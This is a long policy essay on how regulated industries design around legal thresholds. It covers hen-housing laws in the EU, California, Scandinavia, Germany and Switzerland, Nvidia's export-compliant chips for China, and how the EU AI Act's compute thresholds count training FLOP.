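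Nielsen and colleagues recommend that farmers stop using cages, including enriched ones. They rank three problems as highly relevant in enriched cages but only slightly relevant in cage-free systems: restricted movement, too little opportunity to forage, and too little opportunity for "comfort" behaviour such as dust-bathing and wing-stretching. All three affect the whole flock for life. Pecking injuries, stress within the group and mites are major problems in both kinds of housing.

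The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. In LayWel's assessment, the enriched cage had fixed some of the battery cage's worst faults and might improve with better design. By 2023, commercial designs had been in use for many years and still didn't provide adequate litter.

Grilo tries to express the whole difference as one number, starting from the Welfare Footprint Institute's estimates of how long hens spend in pain at each of four intensities. On Grilo's scale, a year of fully healthy life scores 1 and a year with as much suffering as happiness scores 0. A year in a battery cage scores −1.79, in an enriched cage −1.09 and in a cage-free aviary −0.80. A hen moved from a battery cage to an enriched cage therefore gains 0.70 points, about 71% of the 0.99 she would gain in an aviary.

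The 71% figure is fragile because it depends on Grilo's guesses about how bad each kind of pain is, including an assumption that "excruciating" pain is 100,000 times as intense as "hurtful" pain. The figures for "disabling" pain, the second-worst kind, also conflict. Grilo's adjusted estimates are 213 hours per hen in battery cages and 195 in enriched cages, a drop of 8%. In the discussion below the essay, Grilo cites the institute's own estimates as 431 and 155 hours, a drop of 64%.

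Fernyhough objects to the whole approach. She argues that a bicycle costs less than a car but isn't 70% of a solution for someone with a 100 km commute. In her view, a hen needs certain things for an acceptable life, and a cage that leaves them out fails however much it reduces pain. Better data would not settle this, because Grilo and Fernyhough disagree about whether welfare has a minimum standard or only degrees. A ban's purpose can also be read either way. The enriched cage served its purpose if ministers wanted hens to suffer less, but only partly if they wanted hens to be able to behave like hens.

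### Was it only "slightly modified"?

The enriched cage can fairly be called "slightly modified" in its floor space and litter. The allowance per hen rose from 550 to 750 cm², or 36%, but only 600 cm² of that is usable, 9% more than before. RSPCA Assured's comparison of the extra space to a postcard is fair, though limited. Many cages provide only token litter.

The description is wrong about the nest. Hens are strongly driven to nest before laying, and enriched cages give them a place to do it, which battery cages did not. Hens in enriched cages can also perch, and their bones are stronger. These gains are substantial, and they make the hen case weaker evidence for the forecast about AI.

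Floor space was a poor measure of what the enriched cage changed for the hens. The European Commission's 1998 draft proposed an 800 cm² cage without a nest, which by area alone would have been a bigger reform than the enriched cage.

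## Hen laws written in other ways

The Commission's 1998 draft regulated floor space but would have let farmers leave out the nest. California's Proposition 2, a ballot initiative that passed in November 2008 with 63% of the vote, specified neither floor space nor a nest. The law, which made violations a crime, gave farmers until 1 January 2015 to house laying hens, pregnant pigs and veal calves so that they could "lie down, stand up, fully extend their limbs and turn around freely", as quoted in UC Davis' *Evidence based animal welfare recommendations* (2018). For a hen, that included spreading both wings without touching the side of the enclosure or another bird.

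Proposition 2 did not name a type of cage or give dimensions. UC Davis suggests that some voters may have thought they were abolishing cages, but at least one large egg company thought the measure did not abolish them.

### Room to turn around

J.S. West, a family business in Modesto, installed the first enriched cages in the United States, in a two-storey building for 150,000 hens. Poultry World's *JS West Companies installs new poultry housing system* presented the building as complying with Proposition 2. The Humane Society of the United States, which had campaigned for the initiative, held that enriched cages did not comply, according to WATTAgNet's *J.S. West initiates lawsuit*.

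The ballot text did not settle whether all the hens in a cage must be able to turn round or spread their wings at the same moment, or whether each hen need only be able to do so while her neighbours stand still. Both readings were defensible. J.S. West had built its cages to the EU standard of 750 cm² per hen, but a brown hen covers about 1,270 cm² when she turns around, by one measurement from 1989. The cages were therefore illegal under the first reading, though a large cage might pass under the second.

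In December 2010 J.S. West asked a court in Fresno to say what cage size and how many hens the law allowed. FarmingUK's *Egg producer takes California state to court* reports that its vice president, Jill Benson-Woodward, told the International Egg Commission that the company knew only which movements a hen had to be able to make. Other farmers soon wanted the same answer. The Association of California Egg Farmers' *California Egg Farmers Ask to Join Lawsuit Seeking Proposition 2 Standards* (2011) says the association's members, over 70% of the state's egg farmers, were about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on housing and should not have to guess whether it would be legal.

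J.S. West's confusion was probably real, although the industry had reasons to exaggerate its confusion, since a court might suspend a law that nobody could follow. The company had already paid for its cages, and it asked a judge to clarify what the law required, which a company hoping to exploit a gap in the law wouldn't usually do.

By late 2012 the association had stopped asking for clarification and was challenging the law itself. *California Egg Farmers Challenge Constitutionality of Proposition 2* (O'Halloran, 2012) describes a new suit that called the law unconstitutionally vague. Courthouse News reported the farmers' complaint that, without dimensions or densities, they did not know how to avoid the criminal penalties. William Cramer, an egg farmer outside the association, made a similar argument in federal court and lost. According to AVMA's *Egg rules endure challenges* (2015), an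 appeals court held in February 2015, a month after the deadline for new housing, that the wording was clear enough.

The open standard had left honest and dishonest producers equally unsure where they stood. The answer, when it came, came from a state agency.

### Europe's number without Europe's nest

In 2013 the California Department of Food and Agriculture issued a food-safety rule for eggs that set a minimum floor area per hen. Hens in groups of nine or more each needed 116 square inches (748 cm²), which Pew Charitable Trusts' *Interstate egg fight erupts over cramped hen cages* (2014) calls "the EU standard". Smaller groups needed more space per bird, up to 322 square inches (2,077 cm²) for a hen on her own.

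Judging by the two figures, the agency must have allowed room for one hen to spread her wings while the rest kept theirs folded. Nine hens needed 9 × 116 = 1,044 square inches in total. Subtracting the 322 that a lone hen needed leaves about 90 each for the other eight, or 580 cm², which is roughly what a heavy hen covers when she is standing still. Strictly, a food-safety rule could not decide what Proposition 2 meant, but it gave farmers a figure to build to, and that figure fitted J.S. West's reading.

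California's rule adopted the EU's floor area requirement but not its requirements for a nest, litter and perches. According to UC Davis, a farmer could therefore comply by keeping fewer hens per cage or using bigger cages. Barren cages, which the EU had banned in 2012, were legal in California in 2015 if they gave the hens enough space. J.S. West had bought the extra furnishings anyway and was selling the eggs under the name Comfort Coop. WATTAgNet's *California egg producer moving forward after Proposition 2* quotes Benson as saying that the premium on these eggs was "barely enough to cover our costs".

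This case is closer to the popular story about Europe than anything that happened in Europe. Many voters wanted to end "cruel confinement", and the cheapest way for farmers to comply was to take some birds out of each cage. But the farmers had not designed around the number, which a regulator chose after they had spent years asking for one.

It is hard to tell how farmers used the new figure. In 2016 the Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked the state for records to check compliance. The department sent some but blacked out the cage dimensions as trade secrets, according to the group's *Exposing the Living Conditions of Hens Used by the Egg Industry*. Anyone checking whether cages clustered at 116 square inches would have needed those dimensions. Activists from DxE, an animal-rights network, got into J.S. West's barns and described hens so crowded in enriched cages that they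 could barely move. DxE opposes egg farming and chose what to film, so its report is poor evidence of how typical the crowding was, but it does show how little the two sides agreed on what the law's words meant.

A 2010 California law, AB 1437, applied Proposition 2's standard to every shell egg sold in the state, wherever the hen lived, so a farmer could not avoid the standard by moving to Nevada. Dermot Hayes, an economist at Iowa State University, told Pew that producers would kill 40% of Iowa's laying hens to give the rest more space. Egg prices in California doubled between January 2014 and January 2015, though AVMA notes that most of the increase had been reversed by February.

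### Proposition 12

In 2018 Californians voted again, on Proposition 12. AVMA's *Another ballot initiative increases housing size for farm animals* reports that critics had faulted Proposition 2 for being vague. The drafters of Proposition 12 had evidently learned from that criticism. Each hen had to have one square foot of usable floor (144 square inches, or 929 cm²) from 2020 and live in a cage-free system from 2022. This time, Courthouse News reports, the state warned voters beforehand that many farmers would have to remodel or build, citing cage-free hen housing as an example.

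The definition of "cage-free" is hard to evade. Hens must be free to roam, with scratching areas, perches, nest boxes and places to dust-bathe. Farm workers must also be able to look after the birds while standing in the hens' own floor space. An enriched cage that has been enlarged, better furnished and renamed still fails the definition if a worker can't stand up in it.

Proposition 12 kept the old list of movements as well. The state's summary, quoted in California Insider's *DOJ sues California over regulations allegedly pushing up egg prices*, refers to "freedom of movement, cage-free design, and specified minimum floor space". A housing system has to pass an open standard, a category ban and a threshold rule, so a design that exploits a weakness in one will probably fail another. The voters also extended the sales rule to liquid egg, which AB 1437 had left out. Since 2024, farms that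 supply the state have needed a certificate of compliance.

J.S. West used its enriched cages legally for about eleven years, until voters changed the rule. No court ever ruled that the cages were a trick.

The best evidence that California's egg farmers have complied with the state's hen laws is that they now defend them. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) sued California, arguing that federal egg-inspection law overrides the state's rules. Within a month the Association of California Egg Farmers, which had called Proposition 2 unconstitutional in 2012, asked to join the case on the state's side. Daily Journal's *California egg farmers reverse course, defend welfare laws in federal suit* compares the farmers to the carmakers who came to accept California's emissions standards. Farmers who have paid for cage-free barns don't want to compete with cheap cage eggs from other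 states, so they have a reason to protect the existing laws. In Europe, by contrast, farmers opposed the next reform because they had already paid for enriched cages.

California's law was still in force in early December 2026, and the federal case against it was unfinished. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. The State of California*, Judge Mark Scarsi dismissed the case in March 2026 because the government had not shown standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue, and the government filed an amended complaint on 1 April. The court later let the amended case go ahead but allowed California to appeal immediately on standing, as Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* reports. A federal judge also dismissed the government's lawsuit over a similar law in Michigan. That ruling was also based on standing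 and left open whether the state law conflicts with the federal one, according to Arney (2026), *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*.

Opponents have also failed in Congress. Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* announced in late 2026 the defeat of the Save Our Bacon Act, a bill aimed at Proposition 12's rules on meat. (Humane World is the new name of the Humane Society of the United States.) Millstein (2026), in *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives*, counts Congress, the Trump administration and the pork industry among the law's attackers. Opponents no longer argue about what the words mean, as egg farmers did from 2010 to 2015 when they said they could not understand the law. They now dispute California's right to pass it.

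### Clear bans and foreign eggs

Denmark tried an open standard much earlier. A 1950 act required anyone keeping animals to treat them properly, give them "suitable accommodation" and spare them unnecessary suffering. The Danes interpreted this as forbidding battery cages, and for many years the country had none.

Then Danish companies built cage farms just over the border in Germany and brought the eggs home. By the 1970s farmers were evading the law in Denmark itself, installing battery cages without fear of punishment and in some cases with government grants. In 1979 parliament gave up and legalised cages with at least 600 cm² per hen. Even this requirement turned Denmark from an egg exporter into an importer.

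The vague wording of Denmark's law made it easier for officials to overlook cages, but a law that banned cages by name would not have kept out imported eggs. Denmark would have needed a sales ban like California's to do that.

Sweden banned cages by name. Its Animal Welfare Act of 1988 was to end their use from 1999, provided that their replacement did not harm the birds' health, require more medication, lead to beak trimming or worsen working conditions. For several years neither the government nor the industry did much to find such a replacement. The industry then said the conditions were almost impossible to meet. More than 40% of producers said they would stop producing eggs, and imports were forecast to rise to over 60% of the market.

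That last threat was exaggerated, because Swedish flocks were almost free of salmonella, which entitled the country to refuse eggs from nearly everywhere else in the EU. But the law did conflict with itself, since cage-free farmers usually trimmed beaks. Ragnar Tauson, a Swedish scientist who had spent years improving cages, agreed that the conditions and the ban were incompatible, and began work on enriched cages. In 1997 the government suspended the ban and instead required all cages to be enriched.

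The Swedish producers didn't need a loophole either. Their ban had a distant date and demanding conditions, and they waited until the government had to choose between keeping the date and keeping the conditions. Some of this was surely tactical, since an industry that expects to get a delay by having no alternative ready has little reason to develop one.

### A German cage with a new name, and the egg labels

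Germany came closer to re-describing the cage. It decided against the enriched cage in 2001, but five years later, under a different government, it allowed a bigger version under the name "small group housing". Each hen got 800 cm², or 900 cm² if she weighed more than two kilograms, and each unit had to cover at least 2.5 m².

In October 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the small-group rules on procedural grounds. The ministry had consulted its animal-welfare commission only after making up its mind, and the court held that this was not proper consultation. The rules lapsed in March 2012, but the cages, which Germany had first refused in 2001, stayed in use while the federal government and the states argued about an end date. They eventually settled on the end of 2025, with extensions to 2028 for farmers who would suffer particular hardship.

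The new name gave producers little advantage in the shops, because EU law already restricted what they could call their eggs. In the early 1980s the number of names for housing systems had been growing, and none had an official meaning. A producer could sell eggs as "free range" even if the hens ranged only inside a shed. In 1985 the EU fixed four names and the conditions for using each.

| Name on the box | Most hens allowed | Area per hen | Other conditions |
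|---|---|---|---|
| Free range | 1,000 per hectare outdoors | 10 m² of land | Daytime access to ground mainly covered with plants |
| Semi-intensive | 4,000 per hectare outdoors | 2.5 m² of land | The same |
| Deep litter | 7 per m² indoors | about 1,430 cm² of floor | Litter on a third of the floor |
| Perchery or barn | 25 per m² indoors | 400 cm² of floor | 15 cm of perch per hen |

Eggs without one of these names counted as cage eggs, the least valuable class. Much of the rule's effect came from this default, because producers gained nothing by inventing a fifth name. The renaming slowed at once, and farmers also changed how they kept their hens. No EU country then limited how many hens a farmer could keep on a barn floor, but a farmer who kept eight per square metre could not label the eggs "deep litter" and so lost the higher price.

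The labels had two weaknesses. First, they didn't restrict brand names, so a box of cage eggs could still show a farmyard and use a name like Comfort Coop. Second, a label could mislead shoppers if its definition was loose. The perchery, or "barn", label allowed each hen less floor space than the EU's 1986 law required in a battery cage. The comparison is not entirely fair, because hens in a perchery can also use the height of the building, but a shopper who read "barn" probably didn't picture so little floor space.

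The EU dealt with much of the first weakness in 2004, when it required the farming method to be printed on every box and stamped on the egg as a number. Eggs from Germany's "small groups" were stamped 3, the number for cages.

### Approval before sale

Switzerland has gone furthest in deciding what counts as adequate housing before anyone builds it. Swiss voters approved an animal-protection law in a 1978 referendum, after hearing what it would cost, and battery cages were gone by 1992. The hen rule sets an unusual threshold by forbidding enclosures for fewer than forty birds.

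That number dates from a time when cages held four or five hens, but many enriched cages now hold well over forty. If group size were the only test, a manufacturer could sell the EU's standard enriched cage in Switzerland.

But Swiss law also requires manufacturers to get federal approval for mass-produced housing systems before selling them. The manufacturer has to show that the system meets the animals' needs, if necessary through trials on working farms. The authorities can reject a design that meets the numerical requirement but defeats its purpose, without any change in the law. Farmers then buy systems that the authorities have already examined. Under this system, J.S. West would have known whether its housing was acceptable before it put up the building.

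Approval has drawbacks. The government needs people who can test henhouses, and they may prefer designs they already know. Hens did rather badly in the first approved aviaries, and it took years of experience to improve the designs. Switzerland could accept this partly because it is outside the EU and could limit imports of cheaper eggs. Even so, Swiss farmers have never kept enough hens to supply the whole country, and some imported eggs come from housing that manufacturers may not sell in Switzerland.

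## Chips redesigned to fit US export limits

Swiss officials examine a housing system before a manufacturer may sell it, whereas American officials published numerical limits for AI chips and left manufacturers to work out which products they could export. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI models, responded with chips for China that stayed within the limits, first in 2022 and again after the government tightened the limits in 2023.

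The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, set the limits. Its stated aim was to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A company needs a licence to export a chip that reaches the limits, but in 2022 BIS announced that it would normally refuse licences, so the rule was in practice a ban.

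### The 2022 rule and the A800

Under the rule that BIS (2022) released on 7 October, a chip needed a licence to be exported to China only if it reached two limits at once. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips, excluding its memory.

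Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's links run at 600 GB/s, exactly at one limit, and its score of 4,992 was 4% over the other, so it needed a licence. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could have avoided it by slowing either the arithmetic or the links, and it slowed the links. The A800, its version for China, has the same score but exchanges data at 400 GB/s, according to a distributor's figures in a story carried by FXEmpire. It therefore needed no licence.

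The HotHardware article *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the other main specifications were the same or nearly the same. It also raised the possibility that Nvidia had left itself room to sell a 500 GB/s version later, since 400 GB/s was well below the rule's limit.

The rule covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate, so Nvidia could not ship ordinary A100s with the links slowed in software. It made the A800 instead, and said publicly that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

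Nvidia knew about the test before the public did. According to a company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, Nvidia received notice on 26 August 2022 that it needed export licences, with immediate effect, for the A100, the forthcoming H100, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both arithmetic and link speed. Nvidia confirmed the A800's existence on 7 November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). That was 73 days after the notice and a month after the public rule.

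### What the slower links cost

In March 2023 Nvidia adapted the H100 in the same way. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of roughly 15,800, and has 900 GB/s links. The version for China, the H800, kept the same arithmetic speed but had 400 GB/s links. It scored more than three times the limit but was still exempt, because the 2022 rule did not limit arithmetic speed for chips with slow links. Fortune (2023) describes both chips for China as cleverly tweaked and relabelled.

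BIS had a reason for testing the links. Developers train a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. If the links are slow, processors stand idle while they wait for data. But waiting takes up only part of a training run. Suppose a group of A100s spends 10% of its time waiting for transfers, an invented figure. With A800s, each transfer takes 1.5 times as long, and the length of the run relative to the original is:

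0.90 + 0.10 × (600 ÷ 400) = 1.05

The run takes 5% longer. Under the same assumption, replacing H100s with H800s lengthens the run by 12.5%. Engineers can reduce the delay by having chips calculate while data are in transit.

Chinese developers used the redesigned chips efficiently. Baichuan, a Beijing company, reported in 2023 that it had trained its Baichuan 2 models on 1,024 A800s, with each chip performing more than 180 trillion operations per second. That is about 58% of the chip's theoretical maximum, which is a good rate on any hardware.

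The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3 model, described in a technical report released in December 2024. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months, using software that ran calculations and data transfers at the same time. V3 matched leading American models on many standard tests, and DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on it. By then the US government had blocked new H800 sales for over a year, but chips already in China could still be used.

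### The 2023 revision and the H20

BIS announced new limits on 17 October 2023. BIS (2023) explained that it had learned exempt chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The revision dropped the link test, so any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, regardless of how fast its links were. This covered the A800 and the H800. The rule took effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule already applied to the company's most powerful data-centre chips.

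The revision also added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips in place of one large one. The A100 covers 826 mm², so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have scored only 1,664, far below 4,800, but each would still have had a density of 6.0. The new rule catches such chips. (It would not catch the same design cut into four, because each part would score 1,248 and the density limits start at a score of 1,600.)

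For data-centre chips, the combined limits work like this:

| Processing score | Performance density at which controls begin |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any density |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 |
| below 1,600 | no limit |

Exporters of the less dense chips in the middle two rows could notify BIS 25 days in advance instead of applying for a licence, and ship if officials did not object.

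Nvidia designed the H20 for the third row. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its area is about 814 mm², which gives a density of 2.9. The score is 1.3% below 2,400, where that density would have been too high. The H20 is much closer to bunching than the A800 was. TweakTown reported that Nvidia had meant to launch the H20 on 16 November 2023, a month after BIS announced the limits, but postponed it. Sales began in 2024.

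| Chip | Processing score | Link speed | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | licence | licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | exempt | licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | licence | licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | exempt | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | exempt | exempt |

Nvidia cut back the H20 far more than the earlier chips. The 2023 limits restricted arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, and the H20 has about 15% of the H800's. If the chips ran equally efficiently, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 13,700 H20s to train V3 in the same time. But BIS had stopped counting link speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s. The limits also left out memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the original H100's. A model writing text spends much of its time reading its parameters from memory, so the H20 was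 good at running models even though it was poor at training them.

The revision also left sellers some room to seek an exemption by describing a chip differently. BIS exempted chips scoring below 4,800 if they were not "designed or marketed" for data centres, which spared consumer hardware such as gaming cards. A seller fully controls its marketing, but it would still have to defend the claim that the chip was not designed for data centres, and relabelling could not exempt a chip that scored 4,800 or more.

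### From limits to licences

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA (2025), the company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. The new requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed, which made link speed a criterion again eighteen months after BIS had dropped it.

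The policy lasted about three months. In July 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

President Trump went further later that year and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100, so it scores more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times as much as the H20. In January 2026 the government began to consider applications for it case by case, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). After that, Nvidia's access to the Chinese market depended more on getting permission to sell a chip far above the limit than on designing one to fit under it.

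Few of the licensed chips were delivered at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes government records of licences for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most H200s because it wanted to build up demand for its own chips.

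### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Nvidia sold the redesigned chips openly, and while they were exempt, a Chinese company could lawfully buy as many as it liked. Smugglers, by contrast, use front companies or third countries to move chips that need a licence, such as the H100, without one. A better-drawn threshold would not stop this evasion. In 2023 BIS therefore dealt with the two problems separately, adding performance density as a criterion to counter "technical workarounds" and requiring licences for exports to more countries to make it harder for buyers to pass chips on to China.

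A legal chip that is nearly as good as a restricted one gives a developer little reason to pay a smuggler, so BIS probably made smuggling more profitable each time it restricted a redesigned chip.

Renting chips is harder to classify. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, over the internet without any chip entering China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it quotes, thinks the training may have taken place in data centres abroad, so these signs don't prove smuggling.

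BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't get under the limit by dividing the chips between buildings. The law firm calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so it is unclear whether some of them were avoidance or evasion.

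### Did the redesigns defeat the rule's purpose?

Gina Raimondo, who as Commerce Secretary was responsible for BIS, thought companies should respect the national-security goal behind the export limits even when their chips fell within the numerical limits. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* reports that in December 2023 she warned companies not to redesign chips around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI. If they did, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

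Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023) reports that Nvidia said it was following the government's "clear guidelines". This answer is reasonable, because exporters have to know what they may ship, and a published limit implies that products below it are acceptable. The government had also given Nvidia the two-part test in advance. If officials had wanted to stop every chip with the A100's arithmetic speed, they could have left out the link test in 2022, as they did a year later.

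Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, largely conceded the point. "We had the parameter wrong," he said of the 2022 rule at a January 2025 event, recorded in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. He recalled that when he took the job, hardly anyone on his team had ever made a semiconductor. BIS later learned more from chipmakers and AI companies about what makes a chip good for AI.

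His admission confirms that Nvidia did not break the rule and that the rule failed to achieve its purpose. The A800 and H800 were plainly avoidance, because they let Chinese developers train models almost as well as before. The H20 is a weaker example. Nvidia designed it around the limits just as deliberately, but had to remove most of the arithmetic speed that the limits were meant to deny China. The H20 was still strong at running models. Whether that defeated the limits' purpose depends on how broadly one reads the purpose, and even the US government changed its position on the H20 twice in 2025.

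### Months instead of a decade

EU ministers chose to permit the enriched cage, but the 2022 US rule made no provision for Nvidia's A800, and BIS changed the rule within a year to block it. Egg producers also had no commercial reason to hurry, whereas Nvidia risked losing sales every week it had no chip it could legally sell to China. According to Fortune, it had been expecting about $400 million in quarterly sales there in 2022.

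| Change | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia produces the A800 | notice to Nvidia, 26 August 2022 | Nvidia confirms the chip, 7 November 2022 | 73 days |
| Government stops the A800 | 7 November 2022 | notice to Nvidia, 23 October 2023 | 350 days |
| Nvidia prepares the H20 | new limits announced, 17 October 2023 | planned launch, 16 November 2023 | 30 days, then delayed |
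| Government restricts the H20 | 16 November 2023 | notice to Nvidia, 9 April 2025 | about 17 months |

Nvidia's redesign times may slightly overstate how quickly it can adapt to new limits. BIS consulted industry advisers about the 2023 limits, so the company may have started on the H20 before the rules came out, and the A800 needed only slower links. Even so, Nvidia was several times faster than the government on both occasions, whereas egg producers had twelve and a half years to replace their cages and many still missed the deadline.

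The government restricted the A100 in August 2022 with a notice that took effect at once, and it could legally have done the same to the A800 that November instead of delaying. Raimondo's "very next day" was therefore legally possible, but officials first had to find out what a redesigned chip could do and then agree to give up the exports. BIS was also short of staff. Estevez said its budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for a new programme, while licence applications had at least doubled.

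BIS took even longer to address rented chips. Someone pointed out the gap in a public comment on the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern, but its rule on remote access came three years later. BIS (2026) presents that rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the existing limits.

The chips provide the kind of evidence that the hen case lacks. Nvidia said publicly that it had built the A800 to meet the government's test, and when BIS changed the limits, Nvidia changed the product it sold in China. Ordinary cost-saving can't explain why a company would slow down a finished chip's links and then, a year later, sell a chip with fast links but most of its computing power removed.

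Chipmakers had an unusually strong incentive to redesign, however, because they could not sell a chip over the limit in China. Crossing the EU's training-compute threshold only triggers duties, so an AI developer has less to gain from a redesign to stay under it.

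## The EU AI Act's compute thresholds

A company that trains an AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP may sell it anywhere in the EU, but must test it for serious dangers, report incidents and guard it against theft. These duties come from Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act and have applied since 2 August 2025.

The Act leaves important questions open, such as how to count compute and who is responsible for a model that one company builds and another retrains. The European Commission gave its view on many of them in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission enforces the Act according to its own interpretation.

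### Two lines and the duties attached to them

The Act's broader category is the "general-purpose AI model", which "displays significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks. To make this open standard easier to apply, the Commission added a compute threshold. It expects a model to qualify if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

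The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. An unusually versatile model below it still counts as general-purpose, while a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not. The Act's definition depends on what the model can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a developer should not be able to take a versatile model out of the category by selling it as a transcription tool.

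The Act puts the duties on the model's "provider", the company that places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-weight models need to do only the last two.

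The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. Providers of these models must also evaluate them (including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on. Open-weight models are not exempt from these requirements.

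A provider that ignores these duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require it to take a model off the market. But the Act sets no maximum for training compute, so a developer that meets its obligations can train any number of models above 10^25 FLOP.

### What counts as training compute

To check a model against the 10^25 threshold, a developer must add up the compute used throughout training, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to produce all 100. Every operation counts equally, however few bits the numbers have, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to shorter numbers. The American chip score, by contrast, gives an operation on 8-bit numbers half the weight of one on 16-bit numbers.

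Distillation gets more generous treatment, because the developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher model. To take invented figures, suppose a company has a 400-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and uses it to write one trillion tokens of private training text. The company then trains a 50-billion-parameter student on ten trillion tokens, including that text.

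| Step | Compute | Does it count towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | no |
| Generating text with the teacher | 8 × 10^23 | yes |
| Training the student | 3 × 10^24 | yes |

The student's official total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, though the student could not exist without a teacher that was far over it. If the company also sells the teacher in the EU, it must meet the systemic-risk duties for that model. If it keeps the teacher in-house, the duties may still apply, because the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market when the use is "essential for providing a product or service". It is arguable whether that covers a model used only to generate training data.

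There is a reasonable case for leaving out the teacher model's compute, since one teacher may have many students and a small student may be much less capable than its teacher. But without it, the count is a better measure of the compute used in the last stage of development than of the student's ability.

### Arguing a model out, or bringing one in

A developer must estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be months before it has a product to sell. It can attach evidence, such as forecast benchmark scores, that its model is an exception and will not be among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof and must fulfil all the duties while it waits for an answer. The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards make a model safe enough to leave the class,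 since maintaining such safeguards is one of the duties.

The argument should become easier to make over time for models near the threshold, because the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as the leading models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might be close to the best one year and well behind two years later, yet the Act's presumption would apply to it both times.

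The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The extra duties apply as soon as the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

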